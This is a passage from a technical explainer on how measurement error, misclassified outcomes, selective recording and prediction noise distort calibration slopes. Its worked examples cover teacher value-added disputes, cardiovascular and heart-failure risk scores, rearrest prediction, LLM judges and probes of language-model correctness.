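Sometimes a shared error lowers the slope instead. This can happen even when a grader is accurate overall, if it misses what the predictor gets right. *Do We Really Even Need Data?* (Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues, 2025) simulates an outcome that is the sum of ten independent variables, each with a variance of 1, and some noise. When the first variable serves as the prediction, the slope is one. The paper then replaces the outcome with estimates from a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When the forest uses all ten variables, the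 slope stays close to the truth. When it uses only the other nine, the slope falls to nearly zero, even though those nine account for 82% of the outcome's variance. The forest's error then includes the first variable with a minus sign, so Cov(e,p)/Var(p) is about −1.

Prediction-powered inference, one of the corrections for the wealth maps, works here too. The researcher calculates the slope on all the model-graded cases, then uses a random subset with careful human grades to estimate the slope of the grading error on the prediction. Subtracting the second slope from the first gives the corrected slope. In the running example, the true outcome scatters around the regression line with a variance of 0.64. Suppose there are many model-graded cases. If the grading errors scatter with a variance of 0.16, the standard error is half what the human-graded subset would give alone. If they scatter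 with a variance of 1, the standard error is 25% larger than the subset's, and the researcher would do better to use only the human grades.

### A compressed outcome scale

Some measurements track the true outcome but understate its differences. If

y = a + k × t + independent noise

then the slope against y is k times the slope against t. Suppose that a grader avoids the ends of a scale and records a true difference of 10 points as 6. The running example's predictor then has a measured slope of 0.6, although its predictions are calibrated. Shrinking them to match the grades would increase their mean squared error against the true outcome from 0.64 to 0.70. A stretched scale does the opposite. When Nab and colleagues simulated an instrument that read 5% too high for all the women, the apparent effect of iron rose from 6.9 to 7.2 g/L.

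Researchers can't detect compression from the correlation or by repeating the measurement, since both results have the same compressed scale. They need a calibration sample with both the measured outcome y and the true outcome t. Regressing y on t in this sample estimates k, and dividing the original slope by k corrects it. Nab and colleagues found that even a small calibration sample improved the results, though it has to be larger when the two measurements are less closely related.

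Compression may also affect only part of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* lists reluctance to give top grades as one of several possible reasons model judges scored work lower than human raters did. If only the top is compressed, the calibration curve flattens there, and a single value of k can't correct it.

### Misclassified yes-or-no outcomes

Errors in a yes-or-no record depend on the true outcome, so they can't be independent noise. If the event happened, the record can only be right or too low, and if it didn't, only right or too high. The effect of these errors is a form of compression.

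The sensitivity of a record is the share of real events that it shows, and its specificity is the share of non-events that it correctly shows as such. If the true probability is q, the recorded event rate is sensitivity × q from real events plus (1 − specificity) × (1 − q) from false alarms. Rearranging gives

recorded rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × q

If a test detects an event with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, an event with true probability q is recorded with probability 0.1 + 0.7q. Regressing the recorded outcome on the probabilities from a perfect predictor therefore gives an intercept of 0.1 and a slope of 0.7.

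| True probability | Recorded event rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 24% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 80% | 66% |
| 100% | 80% |

The predicted risks appear too low for safe cases and too high for risky ones, as they would with an overfitted model. The logistic slope also falls, but not by a fixed factor. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* shows that equal error rates in both classes move the apparent odds towards one. If 10% of each class has the wrong label, true odds of 9 to 1 appear to be about 4.6 to 1.

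If the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply to answers graded by language models. Dividing the slope by the same denominator turns 0.7 back into 1. *Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) explains that in a logistic regression, known error rates change only the link function, the formula that turns the model's score into a probability.

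These corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the prediction. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a risk of 20% and another a risk of 60%. Doctors never diagnose the disease in a healthy patient, but they look harder for it in patients with a high predicted risk, so they find 50% of the cases in the first group and 90% in the second. The recorded rates are 10% and 54%, so the slope is 44/40, or 1.10. If doctors had found 70% of the cases in both groups, the slope would have been 0.70.

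A grader's error rates can also depend on whose answers it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), the language model Mistral Large graded two other models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.382 for one model's answers and 0.094 for the other's. At those values, a 10-percentage-point increase in true accuracy would raise recorded accuracy by about 4 points for the first model and 1 for the second. The interval for 0.094 includes zero, so the grader may have been unable to tell the second model's right answers from its wrong ones.

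Correcting both models with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In one of Fiedler's simulations, the quantity was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other. When the gap was largest, the shared correction gave a more biased comparison than the uncorrected grades. On real questions, the shared correction once gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before sharing a correction.

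The same caution applies to cleaning labels with a model. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) examines attempts to find frauds that the original labels missed. If the cleaning wrongly marks legitimate transactions as fraud, mostly where the fraud detector's score is high, the detector's false alarms are counted as correct detections. For a given amount of cleaning error, this pattern causes the largest underestimates of the false-alarm rate.

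A researcher can test for such dependence by checking a random sample of records by hand and comparing error rates at low and high predictions. *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification* (2023) develops models in which sensitivity and specificity vary with each case's characteristics, and *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) describes software for fitting them.

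When no records have been checked, *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification* recommends repeating the analysis for a grid of plausible error rates. For a recorded slope of 0.7, sensitivities from 0.75 to 0.85 and specificities from 0.85 to 0.95 imply a true slope between 0.88 and 1.17. This range includes values below and above 1, so the data can't show whether the predictions vary too much or too little.

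### Noise in the predictions

Random noise in the predictions, unlike independent noise in the outcomes, lowers the slope. It acts like the coefficient errors of an overfitted model:

slope with noise = slope without noise × Var(p) / (Var(p) + variance of the noise)

Adding noise with a variance of 0.09 to the running example's predictions lowers the slope from 1 to 0.36/0.45 = 0.80 and the correlation from 0.60 to 0.54.

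Whether this is a fault of the predictor depends on where the noise comes from. If nurses measure blood pressure hastily and a risk model uses their readings, decisions depend on the noisy predictions, and the slope of 0.80 correctly shows that they are too spread out. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the mean by 0.80 brings the slope to one, but the mean squared error falls only from 0.73 to 0.71. Removing the noise would lower it to 0.64, so better readings would reduce the error more than rescaling the predictions does. If the developers fitted the model to equally noisy readings, its coefficients are already smaller to allow for the noise, and the slope may be one without correction.

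The low slope is an artefact if the noise exists only in the test. Suppose a language model's predictions vary randomly from run to run, with a noise variance of 0.09. If users average ten runs, the variance falls to 0.009. A researcher who tests a single run gets a slope of 0.80, while the averaged predictions that people use have a slope of 0.98. The researcher should test the average, or estimate the noise from repeated runs and correct the slope for the difference in noise.

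A similar problem arises when researchers reconstruct old predictions from incomplete records. They can check for it by calculating the predictions from both routine and carefully verified records. *The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* does this for a risk score used in atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and compares how well the two versions predict death.

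### Outcomes recorded for only some cases

Recording outcomes for only some cases causes bias when the selection depends on something besides the prediction that is related to the outcome. Among cases with the same prediction, the recorded ones may then have better or worse outcomes than the rest, and the slope changes if this difference varies with the prediction. Recording outcomes only for cases with high predictions does not change the slope if the calibration curve is straight.

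For example, suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a disease and another 1,000 a 50% risk. Doctors test everyone in the second group because the model flagged them. In the first group, they test only the patients with symptoms, who are 80 of the 100 with the disease and 120 of the 900 without it.

| Predicted risk | Patients tested | Disease found | Rate among tested patients | Rate if untested patients count as healthy |
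|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 8% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 50% |

Using only the tested patients gives a slope of 10/40, or 0.25. Counting the untested patients as healthy gives 42/40, or 1.05. The correct slope is 1, so both are wrong, and the first would make a perfect model look badly over-dispersed.

Doctors could solve this by testing a random sample of the patients the model did not flag. About 10% of that sample would have the disease, as predicted. If the chance of being tested is known but differs between patients, researchers can weight each tested patient by the inverse of that chance. This weighting fails if some kinds of patient are never tested.

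The choice of which measurements to verify can also bias the slope. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* simulates a study of abdominal fat and insulin resistance in which only some participants have an accurate measurement of their fat in addition to a cheaper one. When the errors in the cheaper measurement were related to insulin resistance, analysing the accurate measurements from a random sample of participants gave no bias. A stratified sample gave a bias of 10%, and a sample from the extremes gave 30%.

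### The teacher value-added dispute

A long dispute about measuring teachers involves shared error, noise in predictions and missing cases. Value-added models, which some school districts use to evaluate teachers, estimate how much each teacher raises students' test scores after allowing for the students' earlier scores and backgrounds. But a teacher who gets unusually motivated students every year may receive a high estimate for that reason alone. The next class will also be motivated and do well, so the students' advantage raises both the prediction and the outcome. The slope can then be one however large this bias is.

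Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, defined forecast bias as one minus the slope that would result if schools assigned students to teachers at random. Random-assignment experiments had been too small to estimate this bias precisely. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles*, by Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger, reports confidence intervals of ±35% for an experiment with 78 pairs of teachers and ±20% for one with 1,591 teachers.

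Chetty and colleagues used staff changes instead. If a teacher with a high predicted effect leaves a grade, the next year's students in that grade should have lower average scores. The average covers the whole grade, so it shouldn't matter which student gets which teacher. Chetty and colleagues regressed the change in average scores on the change in the teachers' average predicted effect. They based the predictions on years other than the two they compared, so that the same test-score noise wouldn't enter both variables.

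In New York City, the slope was 0.974, which means a forecast bias of 2.6%, with an upper confidence limit of 9.1%. Leaving students' earlier scores out of the value-added model raised the bias to more than 40%, so the method could detect a large bias.

Rothstein (2017) repeated the analysis in North Carolina in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, a comment on this work, and found a similar slope of 1.030. But Rothstein also regressed the change in students' prior-year scores on the change in predicted teacher effects. New teachers can't affect scores from before they arrived, so this slope should be zero. It was 0.144, which suggested that grades whose predicted teacher effects rose had also received better-prepared students.

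Rothstein thought missing predictions were largely to blame. The model can't predict the effect of a teacher who appears in only one year, and Chetty and colleagues had left such teachers and their students out of the averages. Better-prepared students tend to have teachers with higher predictions, so leaving out whole classrooms changes the average prediction and the average score in the same direction. Rothstein put these classrooms back and gave their teachers a predicted effect of zero, the overall average.

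| Outcome regressed on predicted teacher effects (North Carolina) | Teachers without predictions left out | All classrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the previous year | 0.144 | 0.092 |
| Scores predicted from demographic data | 0.035 | 0.001 |
| End-of-year scores | 1.030 | 0.904 |
| End-of-year scores, controlling for the previous year's | 0.933 | 0.860 |
| Gain since the previous year | 0.889 | 0.832 |

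Rothstein's preferred estimate is about 0.85, or a forecast bias of 15%.

In their reply, *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argue that the slope for earlier scores comes from shared noise. Suppose that a school's maths scores are unusually high in 1993 because the curriculum happens to match the test. The high scores raise the predicted effect of a fifth-grade teacher who leaves after 1994, but not that of the replacement, who was not at the school in 1993. They also raise the previous-year scores of the 1994 fifth-graders, who were in fourth grade in 1993. From 1994 to 1995, the fifth grade's predicted teacher effect and its students' previous-year scores therefore both fall, even though the two groups of students are equally able.

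They simulated this process with random assignment and a true slope of one. The slope for current scores was about one, but the slope for earlier scores was 0.138, almost the same as Rothstein's. Leaving out another year of data when predicting teacher effects lowered the slope for earlier scores only to 0.097, because unusual years can affect neighbouring ones.

Their New York data allow a more direct test. They estimated both slopes using different groups of teachers. If the differences in earlier scores reflected lasting differences in ability, about 66% of them should have carried over into current scores, so the two slopes should have moved together. The last column applies this assumption to each slope for earlier scores.

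| Source of changes in predicted teacher effects (New York) | Slope for earlier scores | Slope for current scores | Current slope expected from lasting ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All teachers | 0.171 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Without teachers who had taught the same students the year before | 0.052 | 0.923 | 0.878 |
| Without any teachers who changed grades within the school | 0.031 | 0.968 | 0.865 |
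| Only teachers who changed grades within the school | 0.258 | 0.950 | 1.015 |

The slope for current scores barely changed, which supports the shared-noise explanation. But the main estimate has a standard error of 0.034, so the test can't rule out a small effect of ability.

Chetty and colleagues also object to controlling for earlier scores, because doing so treats noise as ability. They point out that the reduction in North Carolina, from 1.030 to 0.933, equals 0.144 × 0.675, where 0.675 is the coefficient on earlier scores. But this equality holds in any least-squares regression, so it doesn't show who is right.

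Noise in test scores also cannot explain Rothstein's slope of 0.035 for scores predicted from demographic data alone. Chetty and colleagues reply that they found no such relationship in New York using parents' income and other characteristics. The North Carolina slope disappears when Rothstein includes all classrooms, which fits the argument that the exclusions were selective.

The remaining disagreement is about predicting zero for teachers without data. Rothstein argues that the value-added model implies a prediction of zero when it has no information. Predicting zero would leave the slope at one if teachers' effects were unrelated within a school. Chetty and colleagues reply that weak teachers tend to have weak colleagues and replacements. Suppose a teacher with an effect of −1 leaves, and the model has no data on the replacement. Predicting zero for the replacement implies an improvement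 of 1. If ρ is the correlation between teachers' effects in the same school, the replacement's effect averages −ρ, so the real improvement averages 1 − ρ. The slope for such changes is also 1 − ρ, or 0.8 with New York's correlation of about 0.2, even if the other predictions are unbiased.

In their simulation, predicting zero for the 20% of teachers who were missing lowered the slope to about 0.93. The actual reductions were larger, from 0.974 to 0.877 in New York and from 1.030 to 0.904 in North Carolina. North Carolina had more missing teachers, 27%, but a slightly lower correlation, about 0.15. The replacement argument therefore probably explains much of the reduction, but not necessarily all.

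Chetty and colleagues prefer to use only grades with no missing teachers, where the slopes were 0.990 in New York, 1.081 in North Carolina and 0.973 in Los Angeles, with standard errors between 0.043 and 0.048. Rothstein considers these estimates imprecise and notes that they don't adjust for changes affecting a whole school in a given year. In North Carolina, that adjustment lowered the main slope from 1.097 to 1.030. In Los Angeles, Bacher-Hicks and colleagues also found that the main result did not depend on how they handled missing teachers, and agreed that the relationship with earlier scores was mechanical.

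Chetty and colleagues have the stronger case on earlier scores, since their simulation produces the supposed warning sign even when there is no bias. The evidence on missing teachers is less clear, and a forecast bias of several percent remains possible. A slope of 0.86 instead of 0.96 would reduce the average gain a district can expect from keeping teachers with high predictions by about a tenth.

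Even a slope of one would not show that individual teachers' scores are unbiased. Rothstein cites an estimated correlation of −0.3 between teachers' true effects and the bias in their scores, perhaps because schools give some of their best teachers students who are harder to teach. With that correlation, the slope would be exactly one if the variance of the bias were 9% of the variance of the true effects. The predictions would then have the right spread overall, but some teachers' estimates would be consistently too high and others' too low.

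## Risk predictors and probes: yes-or-no outcomes

### Testing risk scores on new populations

A full validation of a risk score in a new population reports the average error, the logistic slope, a calibration curve and a measure of discrimination such as the c-statistic. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of published advice, recommends first comparing the new patients with those in the development data. Many studies report little besides discrimination. In the review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, 97% of external validations reported a c-statistic, but only 31% reported any measure of calibration.

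In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully validated two American scores (PCE and PREVENT) and one Chinese score (China-PAR) for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). They followed 79,497 people in China aged 40 to 79, of whom 4,425 had an event. The slopes come from a regression for the time until an event, so they compare event rates instead of odds, but they have the same interpretation.

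| Score | Sex | Actual events / predicted events | Slope | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCE | Men | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| PCE | Women | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| China-PAR | Men | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| China-PAR | Women | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| PREVENT | Men | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| PREVENT | Women | 1.03 | 0.89 | 0.74 |

The three scores have similar c-statistics, but their calibration differs a great deal. For men, PCE predicted about 1.5 times as many events as occurred. Its predictions were also too spread out, with a slope of 0.65. If PCE implies that one man's event rate is four times another's, the real ratio is on average only about 4^0.65, or 2.5.

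For women, China-PAR has the best slope in the table but the worst average error, predicting almost twice as many events as occurred. Stevens and Poppe found that many studies use the slope as their only measure of calibration. Such a study would have missed this error. Doubling a small risk adds nearly the same amount to everyone's log-odds, so the error appears in the intercept and not in the logistic slope. An ordinary regression of the events on the predicted probabilities would have had a slope of roughly 0.5.

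### What recalibration changed

Li and colleagues then recalibrated the scores on a random 60% of the cohort and tested them on the other 31,557 people. One method replaced only the baseline risk and the average levels of the risk factors. The other also multiplied each person's score by the estimated slope. The table shows the results for PCE in men. The average gap is the mean distance between the calibration curve and the 45-degree line, in percentage points.

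| Version of PCE (men) | Actual / predicted events | Slope | Average gap | C-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, whole cohort | 0.651 | 0.653 | 3.6 | 0.675 |
| New baseline only, test set | 0.977 | 0.655 | 1.5 | 0.677 |
| New baseline and slope, test set | 0.997 | 1.005 | 0.3 | 0.677 |

Changing the baseline corrected the average prediction but left the predictions as over-dispersed as before. Correcting the slope as well removed most of the remaining error. Neither method changed the order of the predictions, so the c-statistic stayed the same. Adding two blood measurements to the scores did not significantly raise it. Recalibration was still useful, because using the recalibrated PCE to decide which men should take statins gave a higher net benefit than using the original.

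The test and recalibration data came from the same cohort, so these results don't show that the corrections would work elsewhere. In an earlier study of another Chinese population, China-PAR underestimated five-year risk by 20% in men and 40% in women, so lowering its predictions there would have made them worse.

Slopes also vary between populations. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* tested four COVID-19 models in low- and middle-income countries and found average slopes of 0.85, 0.79, 0.55 and 0.37. Even for the model with the best average, the 95% prediction interval for the slope in a new country ran from 0.45 to 1.25, so a hospital there could not know in advance whether to make the predictions less extreme or more extreme.

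Missing records may explain part of the average error in China. Three physicians reviewed every suspected heart attack and stroke, which should have kept false alarms rare, but they could not review events that nobody had reported. If the records missed 10% of events at every level of risk, counting the missed events would raise the ratio of actual to predicted events for PCE in men from 0.65 to 0.72 and barely change the slope.

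### Heart failure and misdiagnosis

Heart failure, in which the heart can't pump enough blood for the body, is easier to misdiagnose than a heart attack because its main symptoms, breathlessness and swollen legs, are also common in people with lung disease or obesity. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, tested a version of PREVENT that predicts heart failure on 361,778 patients in Northern California. They counted a patient as having heart failure if a single diagnosis code for it appeared in any outpatient, emergency or hospital record. This method could count patients whose suspected heart failure was later ruled out by tests, and miss patients whose doctors attributed their symptoms to lung disease.

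The effect of such errors depends on which slope the researchers calculate. Suppose that a perfect predictor gives half the patients a risk of 1% and the other half a risk of 10%. The misclassification formula gives these results:

| Errors in the records | Recorded rate at 1% risk | Recorded rate at 10% risk | Ordinary slope | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 10.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
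| Doctors miss 30% of real cases | 0.7% | 7.0% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Doctors wrongly diagnose 2% of healthy patients | 3.0% | 11.8% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Both | 2.7% | 8.8% | 0.68 | 0.52 |

Missed cases multiply both rates and the ordinary slope by 0.7, but barely affect the difference in log-odds. False diagnoses add about two percentage points to each rate. This hardly changes the ordinary slope, but it triples the rate in the low-risk group, so the logistic slope falls sharply. When an event is rare, even a specificity of 98% can make a perfect predictor look badly overfitted on the log-odds scale.

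Yan and colleagues divided the patients into ten groups by predicted risk and fitted a straight line to the event rates, so their slopes can be read as ordinary regression slopes. For heart failure, the slope was 0.79 for Asian patients, 0.98 for Hispanic patients, 1.10 for Black patients and 1.19 for White patients. The slope can't show whether the predictions for Asian patients were over-dispersed, or whether they were right and doctors recorded only 79% of the real cases.

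The slope of 1.19 is more informative. If error rates are the same at every level of predicted risk, diagnostic errors can only lower the ordinary slope, so the slope against true heart failure should be at least as high. The main exception is when errors depend on the prediction. For example, doctors may be more willing to diagnose heart failure in a breathless patient who has diabetes and high blood pressure, which also raise the predicted risk. Heart scans of a random sample of patients at each level of predicted risk would reveal such errors.

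### Rearrest and reoffending

Some courts in the United States use risk scores when they decide whom to release. COMPAS, one of the best known, ranks defendants from 1 to 10. Researchers usually check such scores against rearrest within about two years, although the court may want to know whether the person will reoffend. Rearrest is a noisy measure of reoffending because police never make an arrest for many offences, and some people they arrest are innocent.

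A rank from 1 to 10 is not a probability, so a researcher must convert it to one before interpreting the slope. The obvious way is to replace each rank with the share of past defendants at that rank whom police rearrested. For new defendants similar to those, the slope against rearrest will then be close to one by construction. A researcher can learn little about reoffending from this slope, as an invented example shows. In it, four equally large groups of defendants live in two neighbourhoods, police arrest nobody who is innocent, and the model predicts rearrest perfectly.

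| Neighbourhood | Share who reoffend | Share of reoffenders arrested | Rearrest rate and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| Heavily policed | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Lightly policed | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Lightly policed | 60% | 25% | 15% |

The slope is exactly one against rearrest and 0.89 against reoffending. Although both slopes are close to one, the average prediction is 20% when 40% of the defendants reoffend, and a prediction of 15% covers one group in which 20% reoffend and another in which 60% do. A judge who released people with low predictions would release some who are likely to reoffend but have low predictions because they are lightly policed.

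If police arrested half of the reoffenders in each neighbourhood, a perfect predictor of rearrest would give risks of 10% and 30%. Its slope against rearrest would still be 1, but its slope against reoffending would be 2. A slope of 1 on rearrest data can therefore occur when predictions of reoffending vary slightly too much or far too little.

A slope of one against rearrest shows that the predictions have the right spread for rearrest, which is enough to forecast how many defendants will return to court. To learn about reoffending, researchers also need evidence on how the chance of being arrested for an offence varies with the prediction. Confidential surveys can provide some, though people may not admit to their offences. If a judge keeps defendants in jail because of a high score, nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

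### One answer as a noisy measurement

A defendant lives through the two years only once, so nobody can measure that person's risk directly. Researchers can, however, ask a language model the same question many times. Most models choose each word partly at random, so they may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If a probe predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, the true outcome can be the model's chance of doing so, and one graded answer is a noisy measurement of that chance.

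The true outcome for each question here is a probability, such as 0.8, and answers scored as 1 or 0 average 0.8 over many runs. The noise therefore averages zero for every question, so it is uncorrelated with any prediction that a probe makes before the model answers, and it does not change the slope. The errors in medical and police records are different because the true outcome in those examples was itself yes or no, so any error had to depend on it.

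Suppose that the chance of success is 0.2 for half the questions and 0.8 for the rest, and that the probe reports it exactly. Its predictions have a variance of 0.09. Half of all single answers are right, so their variance is 0.25, and their covariance with the predictions is 0.09. This gives

slope = 0.09/0.09 = 1

correlation with one answer = 0.09/(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.60

The noise in one answer has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Averaging 50 answers to each question reduces it to 0.0032, so the variance of the measured outcome falls to 0.0932 and

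correlation with the average of 50 = 0.09/(0.3 × √0.0932) ≈ 0.98

The slope is still one. A researcher who had only single answers might conclude from the correlation of 0.60 that the probe was mediocre, even though no probe could predict the model's chance better.

### Calibration to a response or to a capability

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two purposes of a confidence score. Response calibration measures whether the score matches the correctness of one particular answer, and capability calibration measures whether it matches the model's chance of answering the question correctly. The paper defines perfect capability calibration as the score equaling that chance for every question, which is a much stronger condition than a slope of one or even a straight calibration curve.

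Judging a single answer and measuring capability require different scores. The ideal response score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example above, questions that the model happened to answer correctly have an average chance of 0.68, and those it got wrong have an average chance of 0.32. Regressing the chance on the ideal response score therefore gives a slope of only 0.36, so this score is badly over-dispersed as a measure of capability.

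This matters when someone plans to let a model try a question several times. If the model has a 0.2 chance of success on each attempt, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 0.59. A forecast based on a single wrong answer would be zero. Yang and colleagues tested such forecasts with three open models on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. They compared a linear probe with a forecast that used the true grade of one answer. The figures are mean squared errors.

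| Model | One graded answer, 1 attempt | Probe, 1 attempt | One graded answer, 64 attempts | Probe, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.044 | 0.003 |

For one attempt, the probe was about as informative as letting the model answer once and checking the answer. It needed only the activations from the question, which took less compute than a single word of the answer. For 64 attempts, the probe was far better, because most questions with a moderate chance of success on one attempt become near-certain successes over 64, which can't be inferred from one wrong answer.

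Yang and colleagues estimated each chance from 100 answers and tested several kinds of confidence score on seven datasets. Their measure was the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability. They prove that

Brier score against the chance = average Brier score against one answer − average variance of the noise

This is the earlier result that independent noise adds the same amount to every predictor's squared error. The paper also gives the expected Brier score of a confidence picked at random between 0 and 1, which equals 1/3 minus the variance of the noise in single answers. For Qwen3-8B, the reported scores imply a variance of about 0.019 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model nearly always gets right, and about 0.122 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

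The variance of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.25, so the reliability of one answer on GPQA is at most 1 − 0.122/0.25, or 0.512. Even a perfect probe's correlation with single answers to these questions could be no higher than √0.512, or about 0.72.

The probes beat random confidence on every dataset, but that is a weak baseline. On GPQA, the probe for Qwen3-8B had a Brier score of 0.157 against the estimated chances. By the same reasoning, always guessing the model's average accuracy would have scored at most 0.128, so the probe's miscalibration must have outweighed any useful information in its predictions. The Brier score alone doesn't show whether the predictions were too extreme, too high or too low on average, or wrong in some more complicated way.

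### Probes trained on 50 answers

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used repeated answers to train probes as well as to test them. They asked each question 50 times and used ridge regression to predict the share of correct answers from the model's activations. They studied three families of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, and probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on new questions.

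Miao and Ungar conclude that the model encodes "well-calibrated" information about its accuracy. A correlation can't establish this, because multiplying all the predictions by ten would leave it at 0.80. The share of variance explained is more helpful, since on new cases it falls when predictions have the wrong spread:

share explained = correlation² − (average error² + (1 − slope)² × Var(p)) / Var(y)

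If the 0.80 and the 55% described the same questions, miscalibration would account for 0.80² − 0.55 = 0.09 of the variance, and the slope would have to lie between about 0.73 and 1.60. That range excludes the worst cases but still allows substantial over-dispersion or under-dispersion. Miao and Ungar recalibrated the probe on separate questions before using its output as a probability.

Averaging 50 answers also helps during training. Noise in the training outcomes makes a probe's coefficients less accurate, and errors in the coefficients lower the slope on new cases. Suppose that a weighted sum of 100 activations gives the exact chances in the earlier example, and that a researcher estimates the weights by least squares from 2,000 questions. With one answer per question, the expected slope on new questions is about

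0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16 × 100/2,000) ≈ 0.92

With 50 answers per question it is above 0.99. But asking 100,000 different questions once each would take the same number of answers and give the same result, or a better one if the probe can't capture the chances exactly. Repetition is most useful when good questions are scarce or when a researcher needs the correlation with the chance itself.

Another way to avoid sampling noise is to make the model deterministic. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) set the models to choose the most likely word each time, so one answer per question was enough. But the outcome then describes only that setting. A model that always fails a question this way might succeed on 40% of its attempts under the settings people normally use.

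### What expected calibration error measures

Most studies of probes summarise calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the predictions into bins, often 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. In each bin, the gap is the absolute difference between the average prediction and the share of cases in which the event happened. Then

ECE = sum over the bins of (share of cases in the bin × gap)

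An ECE of 0.10 means that the average prediction in a bin differs from the bin's observed rate by ten percentage points on average, with bins weighted by their number of cases. The formula uses absolute differences, so ECE doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low. The next table shows four probes that predict whether a model's answers are right, when the model is right 20% of the time on half of the questions and 80% of the time on the other half.

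| Probe | Predictions for the two halves | ECE | Average prediction minus accuracy | Ordinary slope | Logistic slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too extreme | 10% and 90% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Too cautious | 30% and 70% | 0.10 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.64 |
| Too high | 30% and 90% | 0.10 | +10 points | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Uninformative | 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

The first three probes have the same ECE but need different corrections. Shrinking the predictions would help the over-extreme probe but harm the cautious one. The slope distinguishes these two, and the average error identifies the probe whose predictions are simply too high. The uninformative probe has a perfect ECE even though it can't separate easy questions from hard ones, so a study also needs to measure discrimination.

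The choice of bins also affects the ECE. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin, so wide bins can hide miscalibration. Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance differences look like miscalibration. A plot of the bins shows whether the predictions in each bin are too high or too low on average, but the slope needs no bins and comes with a confidence interval.

### Platt scaling on medical questions

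Platt scaling corrects scores by fitting a logistic regression to cases that the developers did not use for training:

log-odds of being right = a + b × log-odds of the original score

When the input to Platt scaling is the log-odds of a predicted probability, b is the logistic slope and a is the intercept. Anyone who applies Platt scaling in this form has already estimated the slope, which shows whether the scores were too extreme, and can report it without further analysis.

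Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, show how much such a correction can matter. They took 500 questions from a medical licensing exam and paired each with its right answer and a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles, from textbook prose to casual internet English. For each of four language models, they trained a probe on the textbook versions to tell right answers from wrong ones. The labels came from the exam's answer key, so they had no noise from sampled answers.

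On textbook versions of new questions, the average c-statistic (which machine learning researchers call AUROC) was 0.775, and it was about 0.095 lower in the other styles. The scores worked much less well as probabilities, with an average ECE of 0.341 across the 16 combinations of model and style. Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.135, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced it to 0.234. Mishra and colleagues describe their Platt scaling as having one parameter, but the usual version has two.

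The ECE doesn't measure the direction of the original error, but overfitting is a likely cause. Each probe had 800 training statements and a few thousand activations to weight, so it could fit the training set closely and give extreme scores to new statements. The cutoffs also suggest overfitting. For one language model, the score that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.04 in one style to 1.00 in another. If overfitting was the main problem, the logistic slope before correction would have been well below one.

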